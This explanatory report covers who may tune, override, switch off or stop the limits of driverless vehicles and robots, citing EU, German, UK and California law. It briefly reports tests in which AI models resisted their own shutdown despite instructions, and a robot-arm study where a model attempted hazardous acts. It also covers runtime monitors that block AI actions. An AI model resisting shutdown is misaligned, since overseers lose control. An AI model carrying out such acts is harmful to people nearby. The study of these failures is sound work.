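# Who may override or switch off the operating limits of AI-controlled machines and vehicles

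## Operating limits and the rights to change, override or switch them off

An operating limit restricts what a machine may do, for example by setting a top speed, a maximum force or a forbidden area. A device or program enforces the limit while the machine runs. Lorries, airliners and factory robots had such limits long before AI systems began to control vehicles and robots. Limits matter more when an AI system is in control, because often nobody is at the controls to compensate for a bad limit. It is also less clear who may change them. The maker, the owner, a remote operator, a police officer and a regulator may each have a good reason to change a limit, and their reasons can conflict.

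A parcel company might run a driverless delivery vehicle in a city at a top speed of 30 km/h. If a building catches fire and the fire service closes the street, the vehicle might receive a geofence, a digital boundary that it should not cross. California already has rules of this kind. Local emergency officials may send the manufacturers of driverless vehicles an electronic order to keep out of an area, and the manufacturers must direct their fleets to leave it within two minutes, according to California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026). Digital Policy Alert, a tracker of technology regulation, lists 1 July 2026 as the start date for these emergency provisions.

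### Five powers over one vehicle

Everyday speech calls almost any interference with a limit an override. For the delivery vehicle it helps to separate five acts.

- **Tuning** changes the value of a limit and leaves it in force. The parcel company lowers the cap to 20 km/h in December, when the pavements are crowded.
- **Overriding** exceeds a limit for a time, after which it applies again. A remote operator lets the vehicle reach 40 km/h for a few seconds to get out of a fire engine's way.
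- **Disabling** switches a limit off until someone or something switches it on. A mechanic turns off the geofence for a test, and if he forgets to restore it the vehicle may drive into the next closed street.
- **A conditional exemption** is a rule, written in advance, that lifts or loosens a limit in stated circumstances. The vehicle may enter the closed street if the officer in charge of the fire calls for the medical supplies on board.
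- **Stopping** halts the vehicle and leaves every limit as it was.

Ordinary cars already distinguish between overriding a limit and switching it off. Many have intelligent speed assistance (ISA), which detects the speed limit and warns the driver or restrains the car. According to Volvo Cars' *Speed limit warnings*, a driver can override the restraint by pressing the accelerator further down, or disable the system for the rest of the drive with a button on the steering wheel. In a Polestar, pressing the pedal more firmly pauses the limiter until the car drops below the speed limit or the speed limit changes. How an override ends matters more than how the driver starts it, because a tired driver may forget to restore a limit that doesn't come back automatically.

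The powers also differ in whether people decide in advance or in the moment. Manheim and Homewood (2025) argue in *Limits of Safe AI Deployment* that control over an AI system needs either limits defined beforehand or a human judging in real time. The parcel company has time to consult the fire service when it adjusts the cap or drafts an exemption, but whoever overrides or stops the vehicle usually has only seconds to decide.

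### Hard and soft limits

The person using a machine cannot exceed a hard limit but can override a soft one by a deliberate act, such as pushing harder on the pedal. The speed limiter on European lorries sets a hard limit. Goods vehicles above 12 tonnes must carry a device that holds them to 90 km/h, as a minister told the Irish parliament in Dáil Éireann's *Road Safety* (2004). The underlying law, Directive 92/6/EEC, published on EUR-Lex, allows only workshops or bodies approved by member states to install the device, and it exempts the vehicles of fire and other emergency services. The driver therefore cannot exceed the limit, but an approved workshop could in principle adjust it.

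The best-known argument over the choice comes from aviation. Boeing's airliners had soft limits. Near a threshold, the pilot got warnings and heavier controls but could still exceed it. Airbus chose hard limits, which the pilot could not exceed. Capt. Ron Rogers, an Airbus A320 pilot who worked for the American pilots' union, wanted access to manoeuvres above 2.5 g (two and a half times the force of gravity). Aviation Today (1999) quoted his reasoning that a load above 3.8 g may damage the aircraft, but its integrity "is more severely compromised by terrain impact". His argument holds where the designer failed to foresee a situation and the pilot can see it through the windscreen. It applies poorly to the delivery vehicle, whose remote operator sees the street through the vehicle's cameras and feels none of its motion.

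In what follows, "hard" and "soft" refer to what the human user can do. Engineers sometimes use these words for what the machine itself may do. In *A Practical Framework for Incremental Testing and Technology Maturation of Spacecraft Autonomy* (2026), for example, a hard constraint must never be violated, while the controller may violate a soft one when it has no other option.

### Where a limit sits

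A vehicle's 30 km/h speed cap could be a sentence in the AI's instructions, a rule in a separate program that checks the AI's commands, a setting in the motor controller, or a gear ratio that makes higher speeds impossible. In normal operation the vehicle would drive the same way under each design, but different people would be able to raise the cap.

A limit written into the instructions is the easiest to change, since anyone with access to the text can edit it, and the least certain to hold. In *Refuses When Asked, Complies When Acting*, Grover (2026) had the model GPT-6 Astra control a low-cost robot arm on three household tasks with an obvious hazard, such as putting a knife in a toy basket. The model attempted the harmful act in all 15 trials and completed it in four. Grover then added a step before the first motion that prompts the same model, with the same camera images, to say whether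 it would carry out the instruction. That step would have stopped all 15 hazardous instructions and none of 15 harmless ones. The samples are small, and the check depends on the model it is checking. Still, the model could evidently identify the hazard, but the ordinary control loop did not prompt it to decide whether to act.

Stating the limit explicitly does not solve this problem. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026), a legal study of how societies halt dangerous systems, cites tests in which Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues told AI models to allow their own shutdown. Most models resisted more often when this instruction was in the system prompt, the standing instructions that rank above the user's messages, than when it was in a user's message.

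A runtime monitor is a component separate from the AI that checks each action against the limits and can block it. *Robotics-Inspired Guardrails for Foundation Models in Socially Sensitive Domains* (2026) defines the two main ways roboticists build one. A shield intercepts a proposed action and alters it as little as the limit requires. Runtime assurance hands control to a simpler, verified controller when safety is at risk. *Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (2026) describes a monitor on a modified F-16 fighter. In one test, the pilot flew towards a geofence while descending from 22,000 feet towards an altitude floor. After about 100 seconds, the monitor gradually began to take over and banked the jet to 75 degrees, until it flew parallel to the boundary. In another test, the pilot pulled hard on the stick. The jet did not cross the geofence, and the g-load that the monitor computed stayed within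 its limit, but the load that the instruments measured went slightly over, because software can enforce a limit only as accurately as it models the machine.

Whoever controls the monitor's rules controls the operating limit, even if someone else trained the AI. In *Harnessing Embodied Agents*, Qin, Luan and colleagues (2026) argue for a separate monitor mainly because a deployer can give it different rules for a laboratory and a hospital corridor without changing the model. In 1,000 simulated trials, their monitor intercepted 96.2% of unauthorised actions. When conditions changed mid-task in simulation, it cut the share of runs that continued unsafely from 100% to 22.2%.

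At the lower level of the motor controller, changes require a key or a tool. Universal Robots' *Robot Limits* lists caps on a robot arm's speed, momentum and stopping time. If the owner sets the stopping time to 300 milliseconds, the arm is limited to speeds from which it can stop within that time. Any change alters a checksum, a short code computed from the settings, so an inspector can later tell that the settings were changed. Hyundai Robotics' *Password setting* reserves such changes for a designated administrator. Under Universal Robots' *Safety Configuration*, anyone can view the limits, but editing them requires a password. The same page prints the default password, so anyone who reads the manual can edit the limits in a factory that never replaces it.

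Some limits cannot be placed in the lowest layer of control. A motor controller can hold the delivery vehicle to 30 km/h, but it has no map, so it cannot keep the vehicle out of a closed street. The geofence has to sit in a higher layer, which more people can reach. Monitors that can act only on high-level commands have the opposite problem. According to the spacecraft framework, they tend to intervene unnecessarily and cannot directly enforce bounds on torque or velocity. Different vendors often supply the different layers, so the party that wants a limit may have no access to the layer where it would work best.

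### Who might hold each power

*Principles and Framework for the Operationalisation of Meaningful Human Control* (Calvert, 2025) arranges the people around an autonomous system by their distance from it. Drivers and operators are near the system, while designers, regulators and society at large are further away and exert control through design and rules. For the delivery vehicle, the main candidates are the provider, which is the company that makes the AI system or puts it on the market, and the deployer, which is the organisation that uses it.

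| Party | Powers it might hold | Information at the moment of decision | What it may gain or lose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Provider | Tuning or disabling across the fleet; remote stop | Design, test results and fleet logs; little about this street | Sales; liability for crashes; reputation if vehicles halt too often |
| Deployer (parcel company) | Tuning within the provider's range; stop | Routes, loads and schedules; the street only on camera | Faster deliveries; damage claims; loss of its permit |
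| On-site operator | Brief override; stop | Direct view of vehicle and street; perhaps not the reason for the limit | A finished job; injury; blame |
| Passenger or bystander | Stop | The visible danger, and almost nothing about the system | Own safety; for a few, a prank or a theft |
| Emergency services | Closing an area; stopping or moving the vehicle | The emergency itself; little about the vehicle's controls | Minutes, and sometimes lives |
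| Public authority | Tuning for a whole class of vehicles; exemptions; withdrawal from the road | Reports and statistics, mostly after the event | Fewer injuries; blame for crashes and for needless bans |
| The AI itself | Stop; tightening its own limits | Sensor data within a fraction of a second; no view of what the sensors miss | No legal stake; training to finish tasks may favour loosening |

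No party in the table combines good information, the technical means and an incentive free of conflicts. Perez describes the same mismatch for AI agents generally. Whoever has the legal authority to halt a system may lack the means, the person best placed to see the danger may have neither, and the business that profits from continued operation has little reason to interrupt it. A similar mismatch arose in Austin, Texas, in 2026, when a Waymo robotaxi stood in the road as an ambulance tried to reach a fatal shooting. CBS News' *Viral Austin video renews concerns over self‑driving cars in emergencies* reports that an officer appeared to speak to the company through the car's external speaker, then climbed in and drove it away. Waymo said the car had immediately begun a U-turn to clear the way. The chief of the ambulance service, whose crews reached the scene within 57 seconds, did not believe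 the delay had affected any patient.

The officer could solve the problem because the car had a driver's seat and a steering wheel, but a delivery vehicle may have neither. California's new rules require manufacturers to give emergency crews access to a manual override and to answer their calls within 30 seconds, and NHTSA, the American road safety regulator, has found a pattern of driverless cars interfering with such crews (Moon, 2026, *NHTSA calls out autonomous cars for interfering with first responders*).

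A person needs more than access to the controls to be a good choice for overriding a machine. John McDermid, in the University of York's *Human control of AI and autonomy* (2019), says the person also needs enough time, the relevant knowledge and practised skill. McDermid adds that the knowledge should come from a source other than the machine. A remote operator who sees only the vehicle's own video and map does not meet that condition, however well trained.

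IFALPA, the international federation of airline pilots' associations, wants crews to be able to override or disengage automation instantly and to keep ultimate authority over the aircraft. Inagaki and Sheridan argue that whether humans should have final authority over automation depends on context, since human abilities are limited and authority is tied to responsibility. A person who needs a second to react cannot usefully veto an emergency brake that must act in a fifth of a second. This supports letting the machine brake, but it does not show that the machine should be free to raise its own speed cap, and Grover's robot arm is a reason to doubt that it should.

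### Stopping and loosening

Many people are commonly allowed to stop a machine but few to loosen its limits, because wrongly loosening a limit is usually far worse than stopping the machine needlessly. If a passer-by stops the delivery vehicle without good cause, parcels arrive late and someone has to restart it. If someone wrongly lifts the geofence, the vehicle drives in among hoses and firefighters. Let S be the harm from a needless stop and H the harm from an accident. Stopping is worthwhile once the probability of an accident exceeds S/(S + H). If an accident is a thousand times as harmful as a delay, that threshold is about one in a thousand. Loosening a limit merely to avoid the same delay therefore requires about 99.9% confidence that no accident will follow.

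The escalator, which Perez treats as the simplest case, follows this pattern. Anyone may press the red button, and in London a fine deters misuse. But a sudden halt can throw riders off their feet, and for years Washington's transit authority did not publicise its buttons because it feared pranksters. It put up prominent signs only after an escalator caught a rider's clothing and strangled him. At a station near Boston in February 2026, people walked past a trapped man for more than twenty minutes and nobody pressed the marked button. He died ten days later. The operator then ran a publicity campaign, and when the same escalator trapped a second rider in July, somebody pressed the button within about two minutes. Two incidents cannot prove that the campaign worked, but the first shows that people may fail to use a marked stop button even when anyone is allowed to press it.

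The comparison reverses when S is large. Cutting the engines of an aircraft in flight removes the means of landing it. A chemical plant holds heat, pressure and reacting material in balance, and an abrupt halt can cause the release that the operator feared. Perez notes that qualified staff must therefore shut it down in a set order. A delivery vehicle that stops on a level crossing is in the path of a train that may be unable to brake in time. Driving on may then be safer than stopping, even if it means overriding the speed limit and briefly exceeding 30 km/h.

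These machines need a safe state, the condition a machine should reach when someone stops it. The aircraft's safe state is standing on a runway, the plant's is a controlled shutdown, and the delivery vehicle's is a place clear of the rails. McDermid points out that a car may need a few tens of seconds to pull over, while a ship may have to sail for several days to reach port, or hold its position and wait for rescue. The control system has to keep working during that time, so a switch that simply cuts its power would prevent the machine from reaching its safe state.

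Road engineers call the corresponding state a minimal risk condition, and in practice it has often meant pulling over or just stopping. According to *Automated vehicles* (2026), the hard shoulder usually carries the least risk on a motorway, and a vehicle that has stopped in a traffic lane should try to reach the shoulder or rejoin the traffic. *Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability* (2026) argues that a manoeuvre that ignores the surroundings should not be called "minimal risk". *When Stopping Fails* (Tandon, Tapia Lopez et al., 2026) collects public reports of automated vehicles obstructing traffic after they stopped. In 2023 about ten robotaxis stopped at once in the narrow streets of San Francisco's North Beach and could not clear the road. In Austin, several pulled over in bad weather and partly blocked traffic, including at a ramp. Each car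 had reduced its own risk of a collision but created a problem for other road users. Any full scheme of rights must therefore provide for someone who may move the delivery vehicle again, as well as someone who may stop it.

### Kinds of evidence

Legal texts establish who is entitled to act, but often little more. Of forty AI governance instruments that Perez surveyed, seven contain binding requirements on stopping. Theorists can derive when a machine should defer to a human, given assumptions about the information and goals of each. Engineering tests measure whether a mechanism works under the conditions the engineers chose. Trials with real drivers record habits and irritation that simulations lack, but they mostly involve volunteers and older kinds of automation, such as speed limiters, where the person overriding the limit is inside the vehicle and shares the risk. Surveys and field records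 cover more people but rarely show why someone switched a limit off. Accident investigators reconstruct individual failures in great detail, but they study only cases where something went wrong. Documented disputes show what each party says it wants, though the parties have a stake in the outcome.

Perez's count of AI incidents shows why incident reports and records of daily use have to be read together. Two language models from different laboratories coded 1,213 reported cases of harm, and in roughly 80% of them nobody stopped the system. Where the harm was physical, the missing element was mostly the technical means of stopping it. But a database of harms leaves out vehicles that somebody halted in time, so the 80% doesn't measure how often stopping fails. The database also can't show how many needless stops a broader right to stop machines would cause. Estimating that requires records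 of machines in daily use, which seldom include the rare catastrophes that the limits are meant to prevent.

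## Road vehicle law: who holds each right today

A driver can usually override or switch off a speed limiter without anyone's permission. For driverless vehicles, lawmakers have divided the driver's powers among the manufacturer, remote staff, the emergency services and licensing authorities. The table shows this division as of December 2026, including enacted schemes that are not yet fully in force.

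| Rules | Status | Sets or changes the limit | May exceed it or switch it off | May stop the vehicle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU speed assistance | In force | Road authority; manufacturer within a small tolerance | Driver | Driver |
| Washington State's limiter for dangerous drivers | From 2029 | Road authority | Driver, three times a month | Driver |
| Germany, driverless vehicles | In force | Authorities that approve the vehicle and its area | Remote supervisor, one manoeuvre at a time | Remote supervisor; the vehicle itself |
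| UK Automated Vehicles Act | Full scheme planned for late 2027 | Ministers, through authorisation | Person aboard who takes over the driving, if there is one | The same person; otherwise left to regulations and licences |
| California, driverless vehicles | In force since July 2026; additions in 2028 | Motor vehicle department; emergency officials for closed areas | Police and firefighters may move the vehicle if it has controls | Remote operator; police and firefighters if it has controls |

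### The driver's power over a speed limiter

*Regulation (EU) 2019/2144* (2019) requires every new car in the European Union to have intelligent speed assistance (ISA) and gives the driver the right to switch it off. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2021/1958* (2021) sets the technical rules and lets manufacturers choose between a system that warns the driver and one that restrains the car. A restraining system must begin to cut engine power within 1.5 seconds after the speed shown on the speedometer exceeds the limit the car has detected.

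A driver can choose a setting in which flooring the accelerator is the only way to override the restraint, but manufacturers may not impose it. The restraint returns when the car slows to the limit, when the driver releases the pedal for more than six seconds, or when the detected limit falls. For example, if a driver speeds up to pass a tractor and then enters a village, the restraint returns at the village's lower limit.

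A driver who disables ISA sees a constant warning light, and the system turns back on when the driver next switches on the car's electronics. The manufacturer may also require that someone has opened the driver's door, so restarting the car without opening that door may not bring the system back. Switching it back on must not take more actions than switching it off. The European Transport Safety Council (ETSC), a campaign group, had wanted disabling to require a sequence of actions, so that drivers would notice how it differs from a brief override. ETSC's *Response to draft Commission Delegated Regulation on ISA* also cited a carmakers' survey in which drivers were 90% likely to switch off a system with acoustic warnings. The final rules allow acoustic warnings and do not require the sequence.

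The accuracy standard helps to explain why the limit is soft. A system passes its road test if it identifies the correct speed limit for over 90% of the total distance and at least 80% of the distance on each type of road. A car driven 12,000 km a year could meet that standard and still use the wrong limit for nearly 1,200 km. If drivers could not override the limit, a car that misread a sign on a side road could hold its driver to 30 km/h on a motorway. Under the regulation, the driver remains responsible for obeying the actual speed limit, whatever the display shows.

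The manufacturer has a modest power to adjust the limit. It may allow a tolerance of up to 3% before the intelligent speed assistance (ISA) system reacts, and its map updates determine which speed limit the system applies. It must offer these updates at least once a year, free for the first seven years. Manufacturers also had to report how much their cars travel with ISA switched on, switched off and overridden, and national authorities had to send the combined figures to the Commission every six months for two years from July 2024. Because the system is not allowed to keep a continuous record of individual speeding incidents, these figures can show how often drivers override it but not what they were trying to do.

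When an automated system controls the car's speed, ISA may switch itself off without any signal to the driver. The car's speed then depends on the rules for the automated system. In Germany, section 1a of the Road Traffic Act, in the text published by Haufe, requires that a driver who is still aboard can override or deactivate the automated function at any time. Drivers may look away from the road but must take over at once when the system prompts them, or when it is obvious that the conditions for using it no longer hold. Few drivers will use this power soon. According to the Bundestag's *Autonomes Fahren* (2026), a paper by the German parliament's research service, Mercedes-Benz and BMW announced in early 2026 that they would drop such systems because of high costs and low demand.

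### Limiters for repeat speeders

Some American states deny people with a record of dangerous driving the right to switch off a speed limiter. Virginia's House Bill 2096, which took effect in July 2026, lets a court order a limiter for certain drivers convicted of reckless driving instead of suspending their licences. Washington State's House Bill 1596, which takes effect in 2029, makes a limiter a condition of driving again for some people who have lost their licences through speeding or recklessness.

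Drivers in Washington's scheme can override the speed limiter three times a month. This allows them to speed in an emergency, such as a drive to hospital, but prevents habitual speeding, and the device does not have to assess their reasons. However, a driver who has used all three overrides on trivial occasions has none left for a real emergency. The order also applies to a person but the limiter is fitted to a car, so the scheme works only as long as the person does not drive another one.

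### Germany's technical supervisor

Germany has gone furthest in defining by law what a remote human may do when a vehicle has no driver. Sections 1d to 1l of the Road Traffic Act, added in 2021, allow driverless vehicles to operate in an area that a state authority has approved. The government's explanation of the law gives shuttle buses and goods transport as examples (Library of Congress, 2021), so the parcel company's vehicle would be a typical candidate. The company may not operate the vehicle outside the approved area, and only the authority can enlarge that area. Municipalities have a part in that decision, according to the Federal Ministry for Digital and Transport's *German Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2024).

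The same presentation describes the 2021 design as having no driver and no remote driving, only "technical supervision". The supervisor is a person, for example in a control centre, who can deactivate the vehicle and approve manoeuvres. Rödl & Partner's *Innovationspapier autonomes Fahren*, which describes the draft law, stresses that the vehicle plans and carries out all the steering itself. The supervisor only authorises its plans, specifies a manoeuvre or switches it off.

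Suppose a broken-down van blocks the delivery vehicle's lane, and a solid line separates that lane from the free one beside it. Sections 1e and 1f prescribe what happens next.

1. The vehicle recognises that it can continue only by breaking a traffic rule. It may not decide to do that alone, so it puts itself into a minimal risk state. The Bundestag's *Beschlussempfehlung*, the committee recommendation on the 2021 law, defines this as a standstill in the safest possible place.
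2. The vehicle proposes a manoeuvre to the supervisor, such as passing the van across the line, and sends data about the situation.
3. The supervisor assesses the proposal, and must approve it if the data are good enough to judge the situation and the manoeuvre would not endanger road safety.
4. The vehicle carries out the approved manoeuvre with its own steering and brakes.
5. If the supervisor specifies a different manoeuvre, the vehicle checks it first. It must refuse and go into the minimal risk state if the manoeuvre would endanger anyone.

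The supervisor can deactivate the driving function at any time, but the vehicle must then bring itself to the minimal risk state. The vehicle must do the same if it loses the radio link or detects that someone has broken into it.

Override rights are layered here. The vehicle can cross the line only if the supervisor approves and its system assesses the manoeuvre as safe, but either the supervisor or the system can bring about a stop alone. This guards against a reckless supervisor and an AI that wrongly assesses a manoeuvre as safe. It also makes loosening a limit harder than stopping, which is appropriate when a needless stop does little harm.

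The procedure protects less well against an error that the supervisor and the vehicle share. The supervisor relies largely on the vehicle's own data and so does not meet McDermid's condition of independent knowledge. If the vehicle's sensors miss a cyclist behind the van, the supervisor may miss the cyclist too. The procedure also begins only if the vehicle detects that it has a problem. *Autonomous vehicles law and regulation in Germany*, published by CMS, describes the supervisor as monitoring the vehicle and deactivating it when difficulties arise, but section 1e requires the vehicle to be able to drive without constant supervision. A supervisor responsible for several vehicles may not notice an error unless one of them reports it.

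The test in sections 1d to 1f for setting aside a traffic rule is whether the manoeuvre endangers road safety. The sections do not list the rules that the supervisor may set aside, so the supervisor has room for judgement but little certainty about its limits. Experience has not yet clarified those limits. In May 2026 the Bundestag research service found that companies had not introduced driverless vehicles in significant numbers, although many German cities had trials.

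Germany regulates remote driving separately, under an ordinance of 2025. The draft published by the European Commission (2024) defines a remote-controlled vehicle as one that a person outside it steers with technical equipment. If the vehicle's own planning fails, a remote driver can steer it around an obstacle directly, whereas a technical supervisor still needs the vehicle to plan and perform the manoeuvre.

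### Britain's Act and the UN regulation

The UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 gives more responsibility to companies than to an individual supervisor. An "authorised self-driving entity", usually the manufacturer or software developer, is responsible for how the vehicle drives. Some authorised vehicles need a person aboard who can take over, called the "user-in-charge". The Act generally protects this person from prosecution for the way the vehicle drives itself. If the vehicle signals the user to take control, that protection ends after a set period, even if the user has not responded. The user therefore has a power to override the automation and, at times, a duty to do so.

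A vehicle without a user-in-charge must have a licensed operator. The Act has no procedure like Germany's for approving a manoeuvre, and it leaves much of the operator's role to regulations and licence conditions, so the text alone does not establish whether a remote employee could send the delivery vehicle across a solid line. Ministers have the broadest power to stop vehicles because they can suspend or withdraw the authorisation a whole fleet depends on. The government planned to pilot driverless passenger services from spring 2026 and introduce the full scheme in the second half of 2027.

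International rules are at a similar stage. In January 2026 the UN working party on automated vehicles approved a draft regulation on automated driving systems and sent it for a vote in June. Under the 1958 agreement governing such regulations, a new one can take effect no sooner than six months after countries are formally notified, so a regulation adopted at the June meeting could not be in force in early December. The draft mainly covers how manufacturers prove that a system is safe, through documented safety arguments, audits, tests and reports from road use. It would help the parcel company buy one model of vehicle for several countries, but national law would still determine whether a police officer may order that vehicle to move.

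The Bundestag paper reports that Europe-wide approval is currently limited to small series of up to 1,500 driverless vehicles. According to the studies and companies it surveyed, the main obstacle to wider use is the lack of internationally harmonised rules.

### Emergency officials in California

California sets the operating limits of self-driving vehicles through permits. California DMV's *Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* requires the manufacturer to name the roads and conditions in which its vehicles will drive, and to certify that they cannot drive themselves outside those limits. To change the limits, the manufacturer must file an amendment with an updated safety case and evidence from further testing on public roads, which is 25,000 miles for most light vehicles and 250,000 miles for heavy commercial vehicles. The DMV can tighten the limits much more easily, by restricting a manufacturer's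 fleet size, area, speed or driving weather when public safety requires it.

When a decision can't wait for a permit, dispatchers, police officers and first responders can issue geofencing orders. Section 38751 of the state's Vehicle Code, as published by FindLaw (2025), has governed these orders and the 30-second response times since July 2026. Officials can describe the place in any customary way, such as by street address or junction, and they set the order's initial duration, which they can extend. The manufacturer has two minutes to instruct its fleet. At 30 km/h the delivery vehicle covers a kilometre in that time, so it may reach the fire before the instruction arrives. A fire service that has never used the system also needs to prepare in advance, because a manufacturer can take up to 30 business days to supply the information needed to send orders.

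The law covers sending the instruction in more detail than what the vehicle does afterward. Critics complained that a draft rule went beyond the statute, and the California DMV changed its wording. The department's *Final Statement of Reasons* explains that the manufacturer must "issue direction" to its vehicles to leave or avoid the area for the time that the official sets. The department's public announcement is stricter, describing the area as closed to the vehicles and warning that a violation may lead to permit restrictions or suspension. If the parcel company sent the instruction within two minutes but the vehicle didn't follow it, the company might have met its duty and still face action over its permit.

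An official at the scene must be able to reach a remote operator within 30 seconds, by telephone or through a voice device on the vehicle. The operator must be able to immobilise the vehicle, let the official move it, or move it as the official directs, but the statute sets no deadline for the vehicle to comply. Police and firefighters also have a right to use the vehicle's on-board override system, if it has one. The clause does not name ambulance crews, who may be the first to find a vehicle in their way.

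Most commercial vehicles of 10,001 pounds (about 4.5 tonnes) or more are exempt from the duties to fit a voice device and give access to on-board controls. A firefighter standing beside a driverless lorry may therefore have to telephone the company. Geofencing orders still apply to these vehicles.

Senate Bill 1246, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 30 September 2026, will fill some of these gaps from 1 July 2028. Under the text in GovBuddy's *SB 1246* (2026), manufacturers must acknowledge a geofencing order within two minutes. They must also have enough communications capacity for the most remote sessions they expect to run at once. Without that capacity, a power cut that stranded fifty vehicles could leave most of them waiting for an operator. Remote drivers must be in the United States and hold a licence valid in California.

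The bill's main addition is a requirement that the manufacturer immediately dispatch a "local incident technician" when a vehicle blocks the road after a crash or other incident, or when an emergency official asks for one. The technician must have the authority and ability to move or tow the vehicle. Traffic and parking officers gain the right to request a technician, but the bill does not add them to the officials who may issue geofencing orders, which can close an area to whole fleets.

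Cities and counties can seek civil penalties of up to $10,000 for each vehicle that obstructs emergency work for more than 30 minutes after an official requests a technician. Failing to dispatch one can cost up to $5,000 per violation. The 30-minute threshold gives companies time to reach a vehicle in traffic, but it is long for an ambulance call. A vehicle that blocks a street for 25 minutes would not incur the larger penalty, even if the delay harmed a patient.

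Legislators weakened the rights of people at the scene as the bill progressed. An early version, analysed in the Senate Committee on Transportation's *SB 1246* (2026), would have required an emergency steering wheel that responders could use. By July, the bill no longer required an on-board override if remote staff could put the vehicle into neutral, according to the Assembly Committee on Communications and Conveyance's *SB 1246* (2026). The Reason Foundation's *California Senate Bill 1246 would disrupt autonomous vehicle regulatory modernization* (2026) had criticised the April bill for adding rigid requirements to rules the state had spent two years modernising. Lawyers at Holland & Knight, writing in Legal 500's *California Enacts New Emergency Response Requirements For Autonomous Vehicle Manufacturers* (2026), think the amendments met at least some of the industry's concerns.

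### Vehicles without a brake pedal

Federal rules affect which controls responders will find inside the vehicle. The US brake standard for cars requires a foot control for the main brakes, which makes little sense in a vehicle with no driver's seat. A federal proposal would drop manual brake controls from vehicles designed to run without a driver. Manufacturers would save money and space, and passengers could not hit the brakes by accident or as a prank. The transport department announced further changes to vehicle standards in its September 2026 strategy, Legal 500 reports, even though the federal road safety regulator had warned in July about driverless cars interfering with first responders.

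In California, responders would keep the telephone line, the voice device on lighter vehicles and the power to order a geofence. They would lose a way to hold or move the vehicle without relying on the company. Current state law gives them access to any on-board controls but does not require the manufacturer to install them.

SB 1246 offers a partial replacement from 2028. If a commercial driverless vehicle lacks manual controls, remote staff must be able to drive it as an official directs, turn it off and keep it stationary, or put it into neutral so that the official can move it. If none of this clears the road, the manufacturer must send a technician or a tow operator. Neutral is a weak substitute on a hill because officers pushing a vehicle without a brake pedal may be unable to stop it.

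The remote route is also least dependable in a large emergency. The bill excuses remote staff from the duty to respond immediately when a wider telecommunications network failure, outside the manufacturer's direct control, cuts off the vehicle. An earthquake could cause such a failure just when fire engines need the road. A brake and a simple steering control behind a locked panel would still work and would not require a driver's seat, but they would again raise the question of who holds the key.

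California may have limited freedom to require such controls. Federal law prevents a state from setting its own safety standard for an aspect of vehicle performance that a federal standard already covers, unless the two are identical. The final version of SB 1246 accepts remote powers as an alternative, which makes a conflict with federal law less likely but weakens the right of the person standing next to the vehicle.

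### Exemptions written in advance

A conditional exemption can spare an operator from having to decide while an ambulance waits. In 2018 the Law Commission of England and Wales and the Scottish Law Commission consulted on whether an automated vehicle should be able to mount the pavement to avoid a collision, let an emergency vehicle pass or keep traffic moving, and whether it should ever exceed the speed limit. Human drivers use their judgement in such cases, and police officers often overlook a minor breach, but the programmer of an automated vehicle has to choose a rule in advance.

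Existing rules do not always settle whether a driverless vehicle may break a traffic rule to let an emergency vehicle pass. Under the British Highway Code, drivers should make way for emergency vehicles while obeying traffic signs, and should avoid mounting the kerb. German traffic rules require other road users to clear the way at once for a vehicle with blue lights and a siren. If the delivery vehicle could clear the way only by crossing a solid line, Germany's procedure for driverless vehicles would require it to stop and request its supervisor's approval. An exemption written in advance could avoid that delay and would work without a radio connection.

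The case for an exemption depends on who bears the added risk. Crossing a solid line endangers oncoming drivers, who can often see the vehicle and brake. Driving on the pavement endangers pedestrians, some of whom cannot see or hear the vehicle coming. Speeding endangers everyone nearby, and going from 30 to 40 km/h raises the vehicle's kinetic energy by 78%. A sensible rule might let the vehicle cross a line when its sensors show that the other lane is clear, but let it use the pavement only at walking pace and only where the pavement is empty. Speeding is harder to justify, because a slow vehicle can usually pull over to let an ambulance pass.

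Any such rule also depends on the AI recognising when it applies. The AI might mistake a siren on a radio for an ambulance, or someone might play a siren to make the vehicle leave its lane. Requiring two signals, such as flashing lights and a message from the dispatcher, would reduce false alarms but also make the vehicle miss some real ambulances.

The UK's 2024 Act treats a vehicle as driving legally if the risk of its committing a traffic infraction is acceptably low. A vehicle can therefore meet this test despite an occasional breach. The Act does not list permitted breaches or specify whether making way for an ambulance is a good reason for one. Ministers can give more guidance in the safety principles that the Act requires them to publish.

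Many diesel engines in the United States clean their exhaust with a urea solution. If the tank runs dry or the system develops a fault, software cuts the engine's power or holds the vehicle to a low speed until someone fixes the problem. This gives a haulier a reason to maintain the system, but it could leave a fire engine without power at a fire. In 2012 the Environmental Protection Agency allowed manufacturers of fire engines and ambulances to seek approval for designs that prevent such power cuts.

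This exemption and the European one that frees emergency vehicles from the lorry speed limiter both depend on the type of vehicle. Neither requires anyone to recognise an emergency, so neither can fail because a person or an AI misjudged the situation. However, a fire engine also keeps its exemption on a routine drive back to the station, which causes some extra pollution. An exemption by vehicle type would not suit the delivery vehicle, which needs to cross the line only while an ambulance is behind it.

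## Law for machines, plants, aircraft and AI systems

Factories, refineries, aircraft and ships had rules on who may stop a machine or take it past its limits long before legislatures debated AI, and many of those rules are more exact than the newer ones. California's refinery regulation specifies which worker may order a shutdown and requires a record of every recommendation to shut down. The European Union's AI Act requires a stop button but gives little guidance on when to use it.

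### Stop categories and emergency stops

IEC 60204-1, the international standard for the electrical equipment of machines, sorts stops into three categories by what happens to the power. Suppose the parcel company's warehouse has a robot arm that lifts parcels onto a belt. A category 0 stop cuts power to the motors at once, and the arm comes to rest without control over how or where. A category 1 stop keeps the motors powered while the arm brakes, then cuts the power once the arm is still. A category 2 stop also brakes the arm but leaves the power on afterwards. Schneider Electric, a maker of industrial controls, says builders choose among them based on a risk assessment.

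Cutting the power is not always the safest choice. *Stop Categories*, an engineering guide, warns that a vertical axis may fall when it loses power, so it needs a mechanical brake or something similar. An arm that holds parcels by suction would also drop them. A category 2 stop avoids both problems because it keeps the power on, but anyone who then reaches in to clear a jam is working beside a machine that could still move.

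Engineers often confuse these stop categories with the emergency stop, according to Control Design's *Standards and options for e-stops*. A category describes how the machine comes to rest, while the emergency stop is a safety function that a person triggers with a single action, usually by hitting a button. An emergency stop may use only category 0 or 1. ISO 13850, the design standard for emergency stops (ISO, 2015), covers all machines except hand-held or hand-operated ones and those where an emergency stop would not reduce the risk. According to Leuze, which makes industrial sensors, the stop must act on the whole machine unless that would cause a hazard, and the button must be red on yellow so that people recognise it without thinking.

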